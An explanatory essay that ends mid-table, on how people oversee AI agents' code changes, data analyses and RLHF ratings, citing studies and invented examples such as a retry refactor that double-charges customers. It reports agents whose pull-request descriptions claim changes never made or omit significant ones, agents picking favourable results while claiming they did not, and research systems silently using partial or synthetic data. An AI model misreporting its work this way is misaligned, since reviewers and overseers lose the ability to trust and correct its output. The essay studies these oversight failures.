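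Programmers keep a project's code in a *repository*, a store that records every change. A programmer or agent saves a set of edits as a *commit* and attaches a *commit message*, a short note describing them. To get commits into the main version of the program, they open a pull request, which has its own title and description. A reviewer can then read the description and the *diff*, which shows line by line what the change adds and removes. The reviewer can also look at the results of the *tests*, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and check the output. If the reviewer approves, someone merges the change into the main version.

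Suppose an online shop's program asks a payment company to charge a customer's card. If no answer arrives in time, the program tries again, up to three attempts in all. The payment company may have charged the card just before the connection failed, so a retry could charge the customer twice. To prevent this, the program creates a random key for each payment and sends it with every attempt. The payment company treats requests with the same key as one purchase and charges the card only once.

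An agent opens a pull request called "Simplify retry logic", with the description "Replaces the hand-written loop with our standard retry helper. No change in behaviour. All tests pass." In the diff, a minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign an added one:

```diff
+@retry(times=3)
 def charge(order):
-    key = new_key()
-    for attempt in range(3):
-        try:
-            return payments.charge(order.card, order.total, key)
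-        except Timeout:
-            wait()
-    raise PaymentFailed()
+    return payments.charge(order.card, order.total, new_key())
```

The new version is shorter and easier to read, but it creates the key inside the part that repeats, while the old code created it once, before the first attempt. Each attempt now has a different key, so the payment company treats it as a new purchase. If an €80 payment goes through just before the connection fails, the customer will pay €160.

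The tests still pass because their stand-in for the payment company never charges the card before failing to answer, so they can't reveal a double charge. The stand-in fails to answer once, then accepts the payment, and the test checks that the shop gets a receipt. A better test would have the stand-in charge the card before failing to answer, and would check that the customer had paid €80 in total.

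Nadia, who reviews the request, could miss the fault in more than one way. If she reads only the description and the test results, the new key is an unread decision, because it was in the diff she had but didn't read. If she reads the diff and sees `new_key()` in the last line, but doesn't ask why it has moved, the new key is an unquestioned decision. Adding the sentence "Each retry now uses a new payment key" to the description would help in either case.

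### What code review found before agents

Research from before coding agents suggests that reviewers mostly comment on problems that make code harder to understand and modify. Mäntylä and Lassenius, in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 388 defects from nine industrial code reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. Three quarters were of this kind and had no effect on what the software visibly did. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* found a similar 75:25 split between maintainability and function in more than 1,400 changes from two open-source projects. Bird and Bacchelli's study at Microsoft, *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, found that people reviewed code mainly to find defects, but that reviews were less about defects than they expected.

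These shares don't measure what fraction of the faults reviewers caught. If reviewers found 25 functional faults, the code may have contained 25 or 250. Authors usually run their code before submitting it, which removes many functional faults but not confusing names. Still, a reviewer who looks mainly for untidy code would find little to object to in the retry change, because it is tidier than the code it replaces.

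### Descriptions that don't match the code

Descriptions matter more if reviewers rely on them instead of reading the diff. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared the descriptions and code of 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. They gave each request a score from 0 to 1, made up of three parts:

- scope: whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed
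- file types: whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, really changed
- task type: whether the wording suits the kind of task, such as fixing a bug.

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

A score below 0.61 counted as a high mismatch. If a description describes new tests but the agent changed no test files, the file-type part is zero and the score can be at most 0.6, which flags the request even if the other parts are perfect. A description far too short for its change can still score 0.7 and pass.

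By this measure, 406 requests (1.7%) had a high mismatch. Two of the researchers classified the problems in 432 requests that they had judged partly or wholly misaligned. In 45.4%, the description described changes that the agent had not made, in 22.0% it left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it was a placeholder or boilerplate. The retry request is presented as a *refactoring*, which reorganises code without altering what it does. Among refactoring requests, the most common problem was leaving out significant changes (40.5%).

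The retry request would probably pass. It has a short description of a short change, it mentions no files that the agent didn't change, and its wording suits a refactoring. The score compares features like these and doesn't measure whether "no change in behaviour" is true.

Gong and colleagues checked the score against their own judgments of 600 requests. Its precision was 0.74, so about a quarter of the requests it flagged were false alarms. Its recall was 0.55, so it missed 45% of the real mismatches. If those rates held for the whole collection, about 300 of the 406 flagged requests would be real mismatches, and the collection would contain roughly 550 mismatches in total, or 2.4% of all requests. This is only a rough estimate because the 600 were not a simple random sample.

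Projects accepted 28.3% of the mismatched requests and 80.0% of the others. This counts against the view that reviewers read only the description, since a false but plausible description would then barely lower a request's chance of acceptance. But one agent, GitHub Copilot, accounts for most of the gap. The table separates Copilot from the other four agents, using Gong and colleagues' acceptance figures for each.

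| Agent | Mismatched requests accepted | Other requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 115 of 406 (28.3%) | 18,282 of 22,841 (80.0%) |
| GitHub Copilot | 8 of 234 (3.4%) | about 1,450 of 2,441 (59.4%) |
| The other four | 107 of 172 (about 62%) | about 16,830 of 20,400 (about 82%) |

Without Copilot, the gap in acceptance rates shrinks from 52 percentage points to about 20. In 74% of Copilot's mismatched requests, the description claimed changes that weren't in the code. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress). This suggests that Copilot had never finished many of the rejected requests. A reviewer can close an empty request without comparing its description with any code. Mismatched requests also received slightly fewer reviews and comments than the others, which doesn't suggest that closer scrutiny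 led to the rejections.

The remaining gap is still evidence that acceptance depends on more than the description. Mismatched requests did worse even after Gong and colleagues adjusted for the agent, the kind of task and the size of the change. Some reviewers may have noticed the mismatch, or agents that describe their work badly may also write worse code. Apart from Copilot, only OpenAI's Codex showed a clear difference, with 62.5% of mismatched requests accepted, compared with 87.2% of the rest. The other three agents had just 44 mismatched requests between them.

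Projects accepted 107 of the 172 mismatched requests from agents other than Copilot. These acceptances weren't necessarily mistakes, because good code can have a bad description. A rejection doesn't show that someone found a fault, either. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of agents' requests and 91.0% of human ones, and that most rejections were due to the project's circumstances. For example, another developer might already have made the change, or someone might have opened the request only to try something out.

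### Accepted without a recorded review

A project can also accept a request that nobody has reviewed. In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found that projects merged 82.6% of Codex's requests, and that the median time from opening a request to merging or closing it was 0.02 hours, a little over a minute. Codex wrote 72% of the requests that Gong's team studied, so most of the acceptances in that study came from an agent whose requests were usually merged or closed almost at once. A minute is too short to study an unfamiliar diff of any size, though the person who gave Codex the task may have read the code before opening the request.

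Codex's descriptions also stood out for their headings and lists, and Watanabe and colleagues found that better-structured requests got faster responses. Clear structure may save reviewers time, or agents may write clearer descriptions for simpler changes. Projects also merged some badly presented requests despite negative comments, so acceptance didn't depend on presentation alone.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 requests by AI agents to change code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. They found that 61.4% of the requests had no recorded review and another 22.7% had reviews only from AI tools, so 84% had no recorded human review. Some people may have read the code without leaving a comment, and the records would not include those readings.

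The same team also compared agents' requests with human requests in the same repositories. Their counts imply that 70% of agents' requests and 69% of human requests there had no recorded human review. Lack of human review seems to be common in these projects, whoever wrote the code.

When people took part in reviews, they handled agents' requests differently from human ones. About 26% of their comments on agents' requests were commands to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with under 2% on human requests. People also reviewed 17% of human requests without any AI reviewer involved, but only 6% of agents' requests. Duma and colleagues counted comments such as "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review, so even these figures overstate how much people examined the changes.

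*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found a larger difference in its own data, where 50.2% of agents' requests received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human ones. When a person did examine an agent's request, it was most often the person who had given the agent the task. This counts as independent review if you see the agent as the author, but if you see it as a tool, that person is checking their own work. Either way, they chose the task and may share the agent's assumptions about it. For example, someone who asked for simpler retry code may be pleased that the new code is simpler.

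AI reviewers don't clearly make up for what human reviewers miss. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), an analysis of 3,109 pull requests, projects merged 45.2% of those that only AI tools had reviewed and 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. This doesn't show that AI review made the requests worse, because people may choose to review changes they already want. The study also examined 98 closed requests that only AI had reviewed. In 60% of them, no more than 30% of the review comments were rated as useful.

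### Instructions that nobody reviews

A pull request can also change how agents behave in future. Many repositories contain *agent instruction files*, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which describe in ordinary language the conventions an agent should follow and the commands it should run. One careless line can affect every later task. The usual tests won't catch it, because they check what code does, not whether a written rule is true, current or wise.

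*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) describes a change to a project called langfuse-python. A reviewer noticed that the change would let Claude use any `cat` command, which displays the contents of a file. Claude could then open `.env`, a file where programmers often keep passwords, and send its contents to the language model. The line would have looked harmless to anyone checking spelling and layout.

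Yang and colleagues studied 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files in 2,246 repositories. In about 72% of them, no person or AI tool raised a concern about the instructions. In a third of all the requests, reviewers commented on other parts but not on the instruction file, which fits the definition of an unread decision. A likely reason is that 69% of the requests combined the instructions with other changes, most often to code. Some reviewers may have read the file and found nothing wrong. But the study only included requests with at least one comment from someone other than the author, so the share without real review is probably higher among instruction changes in general.

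Even comments that did address the instructions often contained no judgment. Of those written by people, 18.9% were bare approvals, and of those written by AI tools, 39.5% only summarized the changes file by file. These summaries may be worse than no comment if a busy maintainer mistakes them for a review.

The researchers then gave three AI review tools 446 of these requests, along with the full repositories, to see how many of the human reviewers' 1,912 concerns they would raise. The tools raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of them. In one case, human reviewers had objected that a file mentioned a folder that didn't exist, but an AI reviewer listed the folder structure as a strength. Where the outcome was known, authors had acted on 71% of the concerns that all three tools missed, so most of these concerns weren't just fussiness.

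The test is limited because it gave no credit for valid problems that people had overlooked, and because it used models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer ones have overtaken. But the gap also reflects what each kind of reviewer looks for. In their original comments on these files, AI tools raised formatting far more often than people did, while people more often pointed out that something was missing. Doctors checking AI-drafted replies also had to spot an omission, a child's missed emergency, and most of them failed.

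### Four shortcuts

Repository records can't show how developers decide that a change is good enough. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about this in July and August 2025. Most had at least seven years of programming experience, and all but one used agents several times a week. They described four shortcuts for reviewing an agent's finished work:

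- treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did
- treating passing tests as proof that the code is correct
- skimming the code, the agent's reasons or its summary for signs of trouble
- trusting the agent in areas they don't know well.

One developer read only the plan, spoke up if anything in it seemed wrong, and didn't care what the agent did in between. But a plan for the retry change might say only "replace the loop with the standard helper and keep the behaviour the same". The agent could follow that plan and still create the key in the wrong place, and someone who checked only the plan would miss the mistake because the agent chooses where to create the key while writing the code.

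Passing tests are stronger evidence, because a test at least runs the agent's code. One developer found it easier to review test results than to go through the code. Another argued that if people took full responsibility for the test cases, they could treat the code as a "black box" and never read it. This would be reasonable if the tests covered everything that mattered, but the shop's tests don't. If the agent writes new ones, it may repeat its mistake of assuming that a payment request that gets no response never went through.

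Skimming works best for problems with an obvious sign. One developer looked through the names of all the methods (named blocks of code) before submitting anything and asked the agent about any that seemed unnecessary. This can expose code that shouldn't be there, but the retry change adds no new method with a suspicious name.

Careful reading doesn't help much if the reader can't judge the code. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They reviewed every line and thought it "looked legit", but added, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Another developer gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when they agreed. That check is useful if the agents make different mistakes, but they may have learned the same bad habit.

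One developer took no shortcuts and read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions based on their knowledge of the code. Developers were more relaxed about prototypes than about code that other systems depended on. Dhanorkar and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to the work of reviewing rather than to laziness. Agents produce a great deal of code, developers find it harder to read than their own, and they feel they have to review it all again whenever the agent fixes something.

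The interviews can't show how often these shortcuts let faults through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. But the interviews do suggest what to look for in an experiment, especially what happens when the tests pass but the code is wrong.

### Thirty-six programmers and the silent faults

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's first version was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained a fault that made the supplied checks fail, and in the remaining two it contained a fault that the checks missed.

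Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to get the supplied checks to pass before handing in their work, so they could hardly overlook a visible failure. The researchers told them that the checks covered only basic functionality and that passing code could still be wrong.

One of the silent faults resembles the double charge. The agent had to calculate how much each club member owed, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this. A participant could find the fault by entering a charge and an equal refund for the same member and seeing that the total wasn't zero.

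Participants fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 attempts, a catch rate of 39%. The researchers traced how far they got in each attempt:

| What the participant did | Attempts (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the supplied ones | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults without such a targeted check, bringing the total to 28. Most failures happened early. Participants nearly always did some extra checking, but in 23 attempts they made only general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In five attempts they had evidence of the fault but didn't realise what it meant.

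Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had caught the fault. In 34 of the 43 attempts where they missed it (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the fault and 5.8 on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. On the tasks where they dealt with the fault, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

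Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People with more experience with AI agents did no better than those with less.

After the researchers showed participants how their solutions to the first three tasks had done, the catch rate rose from 28% to 51%. Participants made extra checks no more often than before, but more of their checks exposed the fault, and they were better at recognising it. Some of the gain may be practice. But Skitka's students were warned that their automated aid could be wrong and still followed the aid, so seeing work you approved fail may be more persuasive than a general warning. One participant in the coding study said they had expected to pass all three tasks, failed one, and then started looking for a "trap".

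A visible failure may have a similar effect, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed a silent fault in 12 of 24 attempts when it came straight after a task with a visible failure, but in only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 attempts came from six people, so the evidence that vigilance fades quickly is weak.

The 39% also depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose. Participants fixed the refund fault 75% of the time, but they fixed a scheduling fault that merged back-to-back classes only 8% of the time. The tasks were short, and one participant said they put in less effort because the stakes felt low. At work, people may take more care with code that handles real payments. They may also encounter silent faults in far fewer than one in three tasks, which would give them less reason to look.

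### What reviewers say they require

Reviewers describe much stricter habits than these. For *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries and asked them the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI.

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Approve mainly after reasoning through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
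| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Block the request if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Pause the review if it is unclear who is responsible for the code | 14.6% | 29.3% |

61.1% of reviewers said they required more evidence for AI-written requests. More of them ran or inspected tests when checking complicated AI-written code (65.0%) than when checking human code (52.1%), but they were less willing to treat passing tests as sufficient.

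Reasoning through the critical cases is the right approach for the retry change. The reviewer would ask what happens if the connection fails before the charge and what happens if it fails after. The second question leads to the key. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), another paper by the same team, based on a survey of 239 practitioners, reports that reviewers' willingness to put effort into an AI-written request depended partly on whether it came with evidence beyond the automated checks. The retry request offers no evidence beyond its passing tests.

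This is what people say they do, and the observed behaviour looks different. Most agent-written pull requests have no recorded human review, the developers in Dhanorkar's interviews often relied on passing tests, and Dissanayake's participants often failed to test the cases that mattered. The difference may partly reflect who took part, since Rahman and colleagues recruited some participants by emailing people who had left review comments on GitHub, who may be more careful than those who merge a change in a minute. Developers may also check a stranger's request more strictly than work they asked an agent to do.

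An experiment by Singh and colleagues, summarised by Rahman and colleagues, gives a more direct reason to doubt that people habitually hold AI-written code to a higher standard. Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject proposed code revisions, and varied whether the label named a human or an AI as the author. They found no statistically supported effect of the label on the decisions. Developers did accept more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. The task was narrower than a full review, where a reviewer can ask who is responsible for the change and how they tested it, but one would still expect the label to make some difference if people had this habit.

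The result for complexity may matter more in practice, because an agent can produce a large change in minutes. In Rahman's survey, 158 people described AI-written requests as harder to approve, and 27% of them mentioned the size of the changes or the amount to review. The misplaced key is much easier to miss in a request with 2,000 changed lines than in one with ten, and "Simplify retry logic" may be only one item in the larger request's description.

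## Data analyses whose reports leave out choices

Readers usually get a data analysis as a written report, and few open the script that produced the numbers. When researchers compared scripts with reports, they could recover only about two thirds of an AI analyst's choices from its report, and about half of a human analyst's.

### The garden of forking paths

Anyone who analyses data must decide which records to keep, how to handle missing values, which other factors to adjust for and how to calculate the uncertainty. Each decision usually has several defensible answers, which can lead to different results. In 2013 the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the "garden of forking paths". They warned that these choices can undermine a result even if the analyst runs only one test, because someone who picks a test after seeing the data might have picked another if the data had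 looked different.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) cites a well-known 2018 study by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues. They gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether soccer referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

A single choice can reverse a result, as in this invented example. A health insurer wants to know which of two exercise programmes gets more people with back pain back to work within three months. Each programme had 400 patients, and the insurer knows whether each of them went back to work. It asks an AI agent to compare the programmes. Near the top of its script, the agent writes `data = data.dropna()`, a common command that deletes every record with a blank in it. Here it deletes the 280 patients with no final pain score, although the comparison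 doesn't use that score.

| Patients back at work | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| All records | 240 of 400 (60%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| Records the agent deleted | 140 of 200 (70%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Records the agent kept | 100 of 200 (50%) | 192 of 320 (60%) |

Staff recorded the final pain score at the last appointment. Many patients on programme A missed it because they had recovered and were at work, while those who missed it on programme B had mostly given up because they weren't improving. The agent's report reads: "Programme B was more effective. 60% of patients returned to work, compared with 50% on programme A (p = .025)." These numbers are correct for the 520 patients the agent kept, who all had a final pain score. Among all 800 patients, the return-to-work rate was 10 percentage points higher on programme A (p = .004).

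Deleting incomplete records is often harmless, and it would have been here if the blanks had occurred at random. But the insurer's manager can't judge whether the deletion was harmless from a report that doesn't mention it. The deletion is an unstated decision if the manager has only the report, and an unread one if the agent also supplied the script but the manager didn't open it.

### How ForkSCOPE finds a choice

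Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, present a tool that recovers analysts' choices from their scripts and compares them with the written reports. It uses language models in four main steps:

1. A model divides the script into lines that carry out a choice and lines that don't, such as those that load a file or draw a chart. It has to account for every line, or the program rejects its answer and asks again.
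2. The report is split into separate claims, and a model links each choice in the code to any claims that describe it. A choice with no such claim is a "silent decision".
3. A model groups different descriptions of the same action into one *option*. Two actions count as the same if swapping them would not change what the analysis did. In doubtful cases, the model keeps them apart.
4. A model groups rival options into a *fork*. The test is whether one competent analyst could do both in one script. If not, the options are alternatives at the same fork. Extra runs that only check whether a result is robust don't count.

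In the insurer's case, "delete every record with a blank" and "keep everyone whose return to work is known" are two options for the same choice, because the main comparison can follow only one of them. Adjusting for age is a separate choice, since an analyst could do it with either set of records. When the tool can't settle which options belong together, a person reviews the grouping.

Lists of expected choices miss too much, so ForkSCOPE doesn't start from one. Bertran and colleagues sorted their AI analysts' choices into categories fixed in advance, and Balaji and colleagues note that about a third of 1,120 items fitted none of them. A reviewer working from a standard checklist could overlook choices in the same way.

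### What the reports revealed

Balaji and colleagues applied the tool to 223 analyses of the soccer data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced 204 of them for Bertran's study, under five sets of instructions that ranged from telling the model to be sceptical to telling it to find support for the hypothesis. The other 19 came from human teams in the original study who had shared their scripts. The tool found 3,946 choices, about 18 per analysis, and grouped them into 777 options at 317 forks.

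| Measure | AI reports | Human reports |
|---|---|---|
| Choices in the code that the report alone revealed (*recall*) | about 64% | about 53% |
| Stated choices that matched the code | 92.1% | 84.7% |

Balaji and colleagues also found that around 7–9% of choices were silent. The recall of 64% in the first row leaves a larger share, 36%, unrecovered because recall measures what someone can learn from the report without the script. To find silent choices, the model has both documents, and a choice counts as silent only if no claim refers to it, even vaguely.

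Suppose the insurer's report had included the sentence "We cleaned the data before the analysis." Someone with the script could link this to the deletion, so the choice would not count as silent, but someone with only the report would not know that the agent had deleted anything. If the two measures covered the same choices, 27–29% of the choices in the AI reports would be in this middle group, mentioned but not clearly enough to recover. Some of the gap between the measures may come from the model's mistakes.

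A reader also needs the stated choices to be accurate. Multiplying the two rows gives the share of choices that a reader could recover correctly, about 59% for the AI reports and 45% for the human ones. For an AI analysis with 18 choices, the reader would recover about 12, one of them wrong, and miss the other six.

### How far the figures go

The human reports did worse on both measures, and they predate the use of coding agents in research by years. The problem is therefore not limited to AI, and an insurer that replaced its agent with a statistician would still need to ask what happened to the blank records.

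However, the figures don't show that AI analysts are generally more open than people. There were only 19 human analyses, and teams that share their scripts may not write typical reports. Balaji and colleagues recovered the human choices less reliably and decline to draw a clean comparison. Bertran's standard prompt also told the AI analysts to document all methodological choices, including exclusions and the handling of missing data. But one of the five sets of instructions told the agent not to mention that it was testing how strongly the data could support the hypothesis.

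The share of silent decisions depends heavily on which model reads the documents. When Balaji and colleagues switched from Claude Opus to Claude Sonnet in one comparison, the share roughly doubled, and they have not established which model was closer to the truth. They also tested whether the tool groups choices sensibly, using 19 pairs of options that two runs of the tool had judged to be the same. At least two of the three human raters agreed on every pair. This supports the grouping step but doesn't show whether the model overlooked a sentence in a report.

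An unstated choice may also be unimportant. For example, ForkSCOPE picked up a choice to suppress the program's warning messages, which need not change any result. Only 17 of the 317 forks were both common and contested, meaning that at least a quarter of analyses reached them and those analyses split over what to do.

A report could easily leave out some of the choices that seem to matter. Among the AI analyses, the method for calculating standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an estimate, had the strongest link with whether the analyst found bias. The handling of missing skin-tone ratings had the third strongest. These are only associations, because nobody assigned the choices at random. The silent share also counts a suppressed warning and a deleted group of patients equally, so it doesn't measure how often an omission would have changed a reader's mind.

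### Leaving out the search

A report can describe its analysis fully and still leave out the other analyses its author tried. The insurer's agent might have run the comparison with and without the incomplete records, then reported the version it preferred. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents opposing beliefs about four questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and chose one to report. Agents with opposing beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data.

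Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields then judged 40 of the reported analyses. They saw a summary of each one's exclusions, controls and methods, with about as much detail as a typical publication provides. In 31 cases (78%), at least two of the three reviewers found no major error. They may well have been right about those analyses, but the summaries didn't show that the agent had picked each one from 100, so the reviewers couldn't take that into account. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so almost anyone could run this kind of search.

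The report's own account of how the agent searched may not help reviewers either. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) asked four recent agents for a compelling finding from simulated data that contained no real effects. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with about 5% for an analyst who fixed one test in advance. The request invited them to search, so these rates don't apply to ordinary tasks. But across their tests, Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents sometimes selected results strongly while claiming they had not.

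Evidence from outside the report helps more. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two systems that run experiments and write papers about them. Both sometimes used only part of the data they were given, or made up a synthetic dataset, without disclosing it in the paper. An AI auditor looking for methodological faults was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. Those systems are now old, but a newer system that writes better could still leave out the same facts.

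### When the choices are on the screen

Stating every choice would solve only part of the problem, because readers also have to think of alternatives. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) showed AI-generated analyses to 48 people who knew some statistics but were not experts. Participants saw the agent's choices, the reasons for them and the code. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six named a specific alternative, such as adjusting for a different factor. Another ten said more generally that they would change the model or the factors it adjusted for. The rest seem not to have questioned the agent's choices.

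Participants relied less on an extreme result when the screen also showed alternative analyses and their results. The weight they gave it fell by about 0.28 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the result) to 1 (adopting it completely). They also spent over two minutes longer on the task and found it more demanding. Showing three alternatives gave most of the benefit of showing nine. For the insurer's manager, a second line with the result for all 800 patients might be enough.

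Even a full list of choices can mislead if the wording makes each one look like an improvement. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) describes a team that tries one exclusion after another with an AI assistant until it reaches a significant result (p = .01), then presents the exclusions as better methodology. A reader of that report would know what the team excluded, but not that it had kept trying exclusions until the result was significant.

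### Researchers returning to a finished run

People who assign research to agents face the same difficulty with their own projects. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report how 12 researchers and research engineers described returning to work that an agent had done alone, sometimes for more than 19 hours. All 12 had trouble reconstructing what the agent had decided and why.

One researcher discovered by accident that the agent had limited a sample to 20 when it should have been 2,000. Another found that a single wrong condition in the code had invalidated a whole experiment, and noticed only because they knew the field well enough to find the result suspicious. A third confirmed that the agent had followed the plan but later found an error in how it had done so. Some of the hidden choices were matters of judgment rather than mistakes. One researcher called them "forks in the road"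 that came down to taste, which he thought agents lacked.

Suh and colleagues built Atlas to make such choices easier to find. It draws the agent's run as a tree, with the research goal at the root. Branches show the directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out, along with its recorded reasons. Clicking a step opens a card that explains what the agent did and links to the papers, experiments and findings involved. Users can also go from a finding back to the step that produced it.

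Fourteen researchers each reviewed two agent runs on their own questions, one in Atlas and one in an ordinary workspace with a chat log and a file viewer. The runs averaged 84 minutes and produced about 170 items each. The median rating for how well participants could understand the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it, and all 14 preferred Atlas for this. The ordinary log also contained the directions the agent had rejected, but participants often failed to find them in the long text, so Atlas helped mainly with unread decisions.

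It may help less with choices that the agent never recorded as choices, such as the sample of 20. In the paper's own usage example, a researcher questions how an experiment scored its answers only after inspecting the experiment's code and results. The comparison also relied on participants' ratings and didn't test whether they caught more errors. The best evidence that they might comes from one of six participants who went on to use Atlas for about a week. This participant had gathered from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

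## Ratings used to train language models

Developers use raters' preferences as training data, so a rater who prefers a flawed answer from a language model can affect how the model answers everyone else, whereas a manager who accepts a flawed data analysis makes one bad decision. Ratings may also be weak evidence of why raters chose an answer. In one experiment, an online form showed raters the answer they had just rejected as if they had chosen it, and 91% of the time they didn't object.

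### From a choice to a score

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. In a common version, it has four steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. A rater chooses the better one.
3. A second model, the *reward model*, learns from many such choices to give every answer a score.
4. The developer adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

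The reward model normally receives only the choice, not the rater's reasons. Many reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the two answers' scores, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns the difference into a probability. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the raters' choices.

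Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has €6,000 in savings and owes €5,000 on a credit card that charges 22% a year. He asks how to invest the savings. Answer A compares three funds under neat headings. Answer B tells him in two plain sentences to pay off the card first. A looks more helpful, but B recommends the better decision, because he can't expect a fund to earn 22% a year.

Suppose raters give surface quality a weight of 1 and the soundness of the decision a weight of 0.2. A is one unit better on the surface and one unit worse in soundness, so r_A − r_B = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Since σ(0.8) is about 0.69, raters would choose A about 69% of the time, although a man who followed its advice would keep paying about €1,100 a year in interest. If raters gave both qualities the same weight, they would choose each answer half the time.

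### What optimisation favours

The fourth step can turn a modest preference into a near-certainty. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give its ideal solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to

old probability × e^(β × score)

where β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. If the model originally gave answers A and B equally often, it gives A 69% of the time when β is 1, and 98% of the time when β is 5. About three raters in ten preferred B, but the trained model hardly ever produces it.

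A real model chooses among countless possible answers. Shapira and colleagues proved that, under gentle optimisation, a trait becomes more common if it tends to go with higher scores among the original model's answers. If surface quality and soundness vary equally widely, this means that in the example

change in soundness is proportional to 0.2 + ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the two qualities in the original model's answers. If they are unrelated, soundness improves, but only a fifth as fast as surface quality. If ρ is below −0.2, soundness gets worse even though raters give it some weight. Raters who undervalue good decisions therefore do the most damage when those decisions tend to come in less attractive answers, such as a short refusal, unwelcome advice or a doctor's question about pregnancy.

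### What raters reward in practice

The weights of 1 and 0.2 are invented. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) estimated which qualities predict higher ratings in practice, using 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100. Among answers to the same question, length was the strongest predictor. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, while one that was a standard deviation closer in meaning to the question scored 3.7 points higher. Participants had earlier rated "factual and informative" among the most important qualities, and they perceived longer answers as more factual.

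A longer answer may contain more useful information, so length isn't purely a surface quality. The study didn't measure whether the answers were right. All the features it did measure, together with which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen, explained only about a quarter of the variation in ratings. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise found that length, sentiment and politeness each had limited influence on people's choices.

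Optimisation can still exploit raters' small preference for a feature. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) cites research that attributes much of the measured gain from preference training to longer answers. Researchers have since developed corrections for length, but they tend to find and correct features like this one at a time.

### Defending a choice they had not made

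*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters would notice if someone changed their choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one in each pair. After half of the choices, they saw a single answer on a new page, were told it was the one they had picked, and were asked to justify it. Four times per person, 200 times in all, it was actually the answer they had rejected.

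Raters objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 raters objected to none. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. In an earlier experiment with photographs of faces, people failed to notice 87% of swaps.

| What the rater wrote | Swaps (of 200) |
|---|---|
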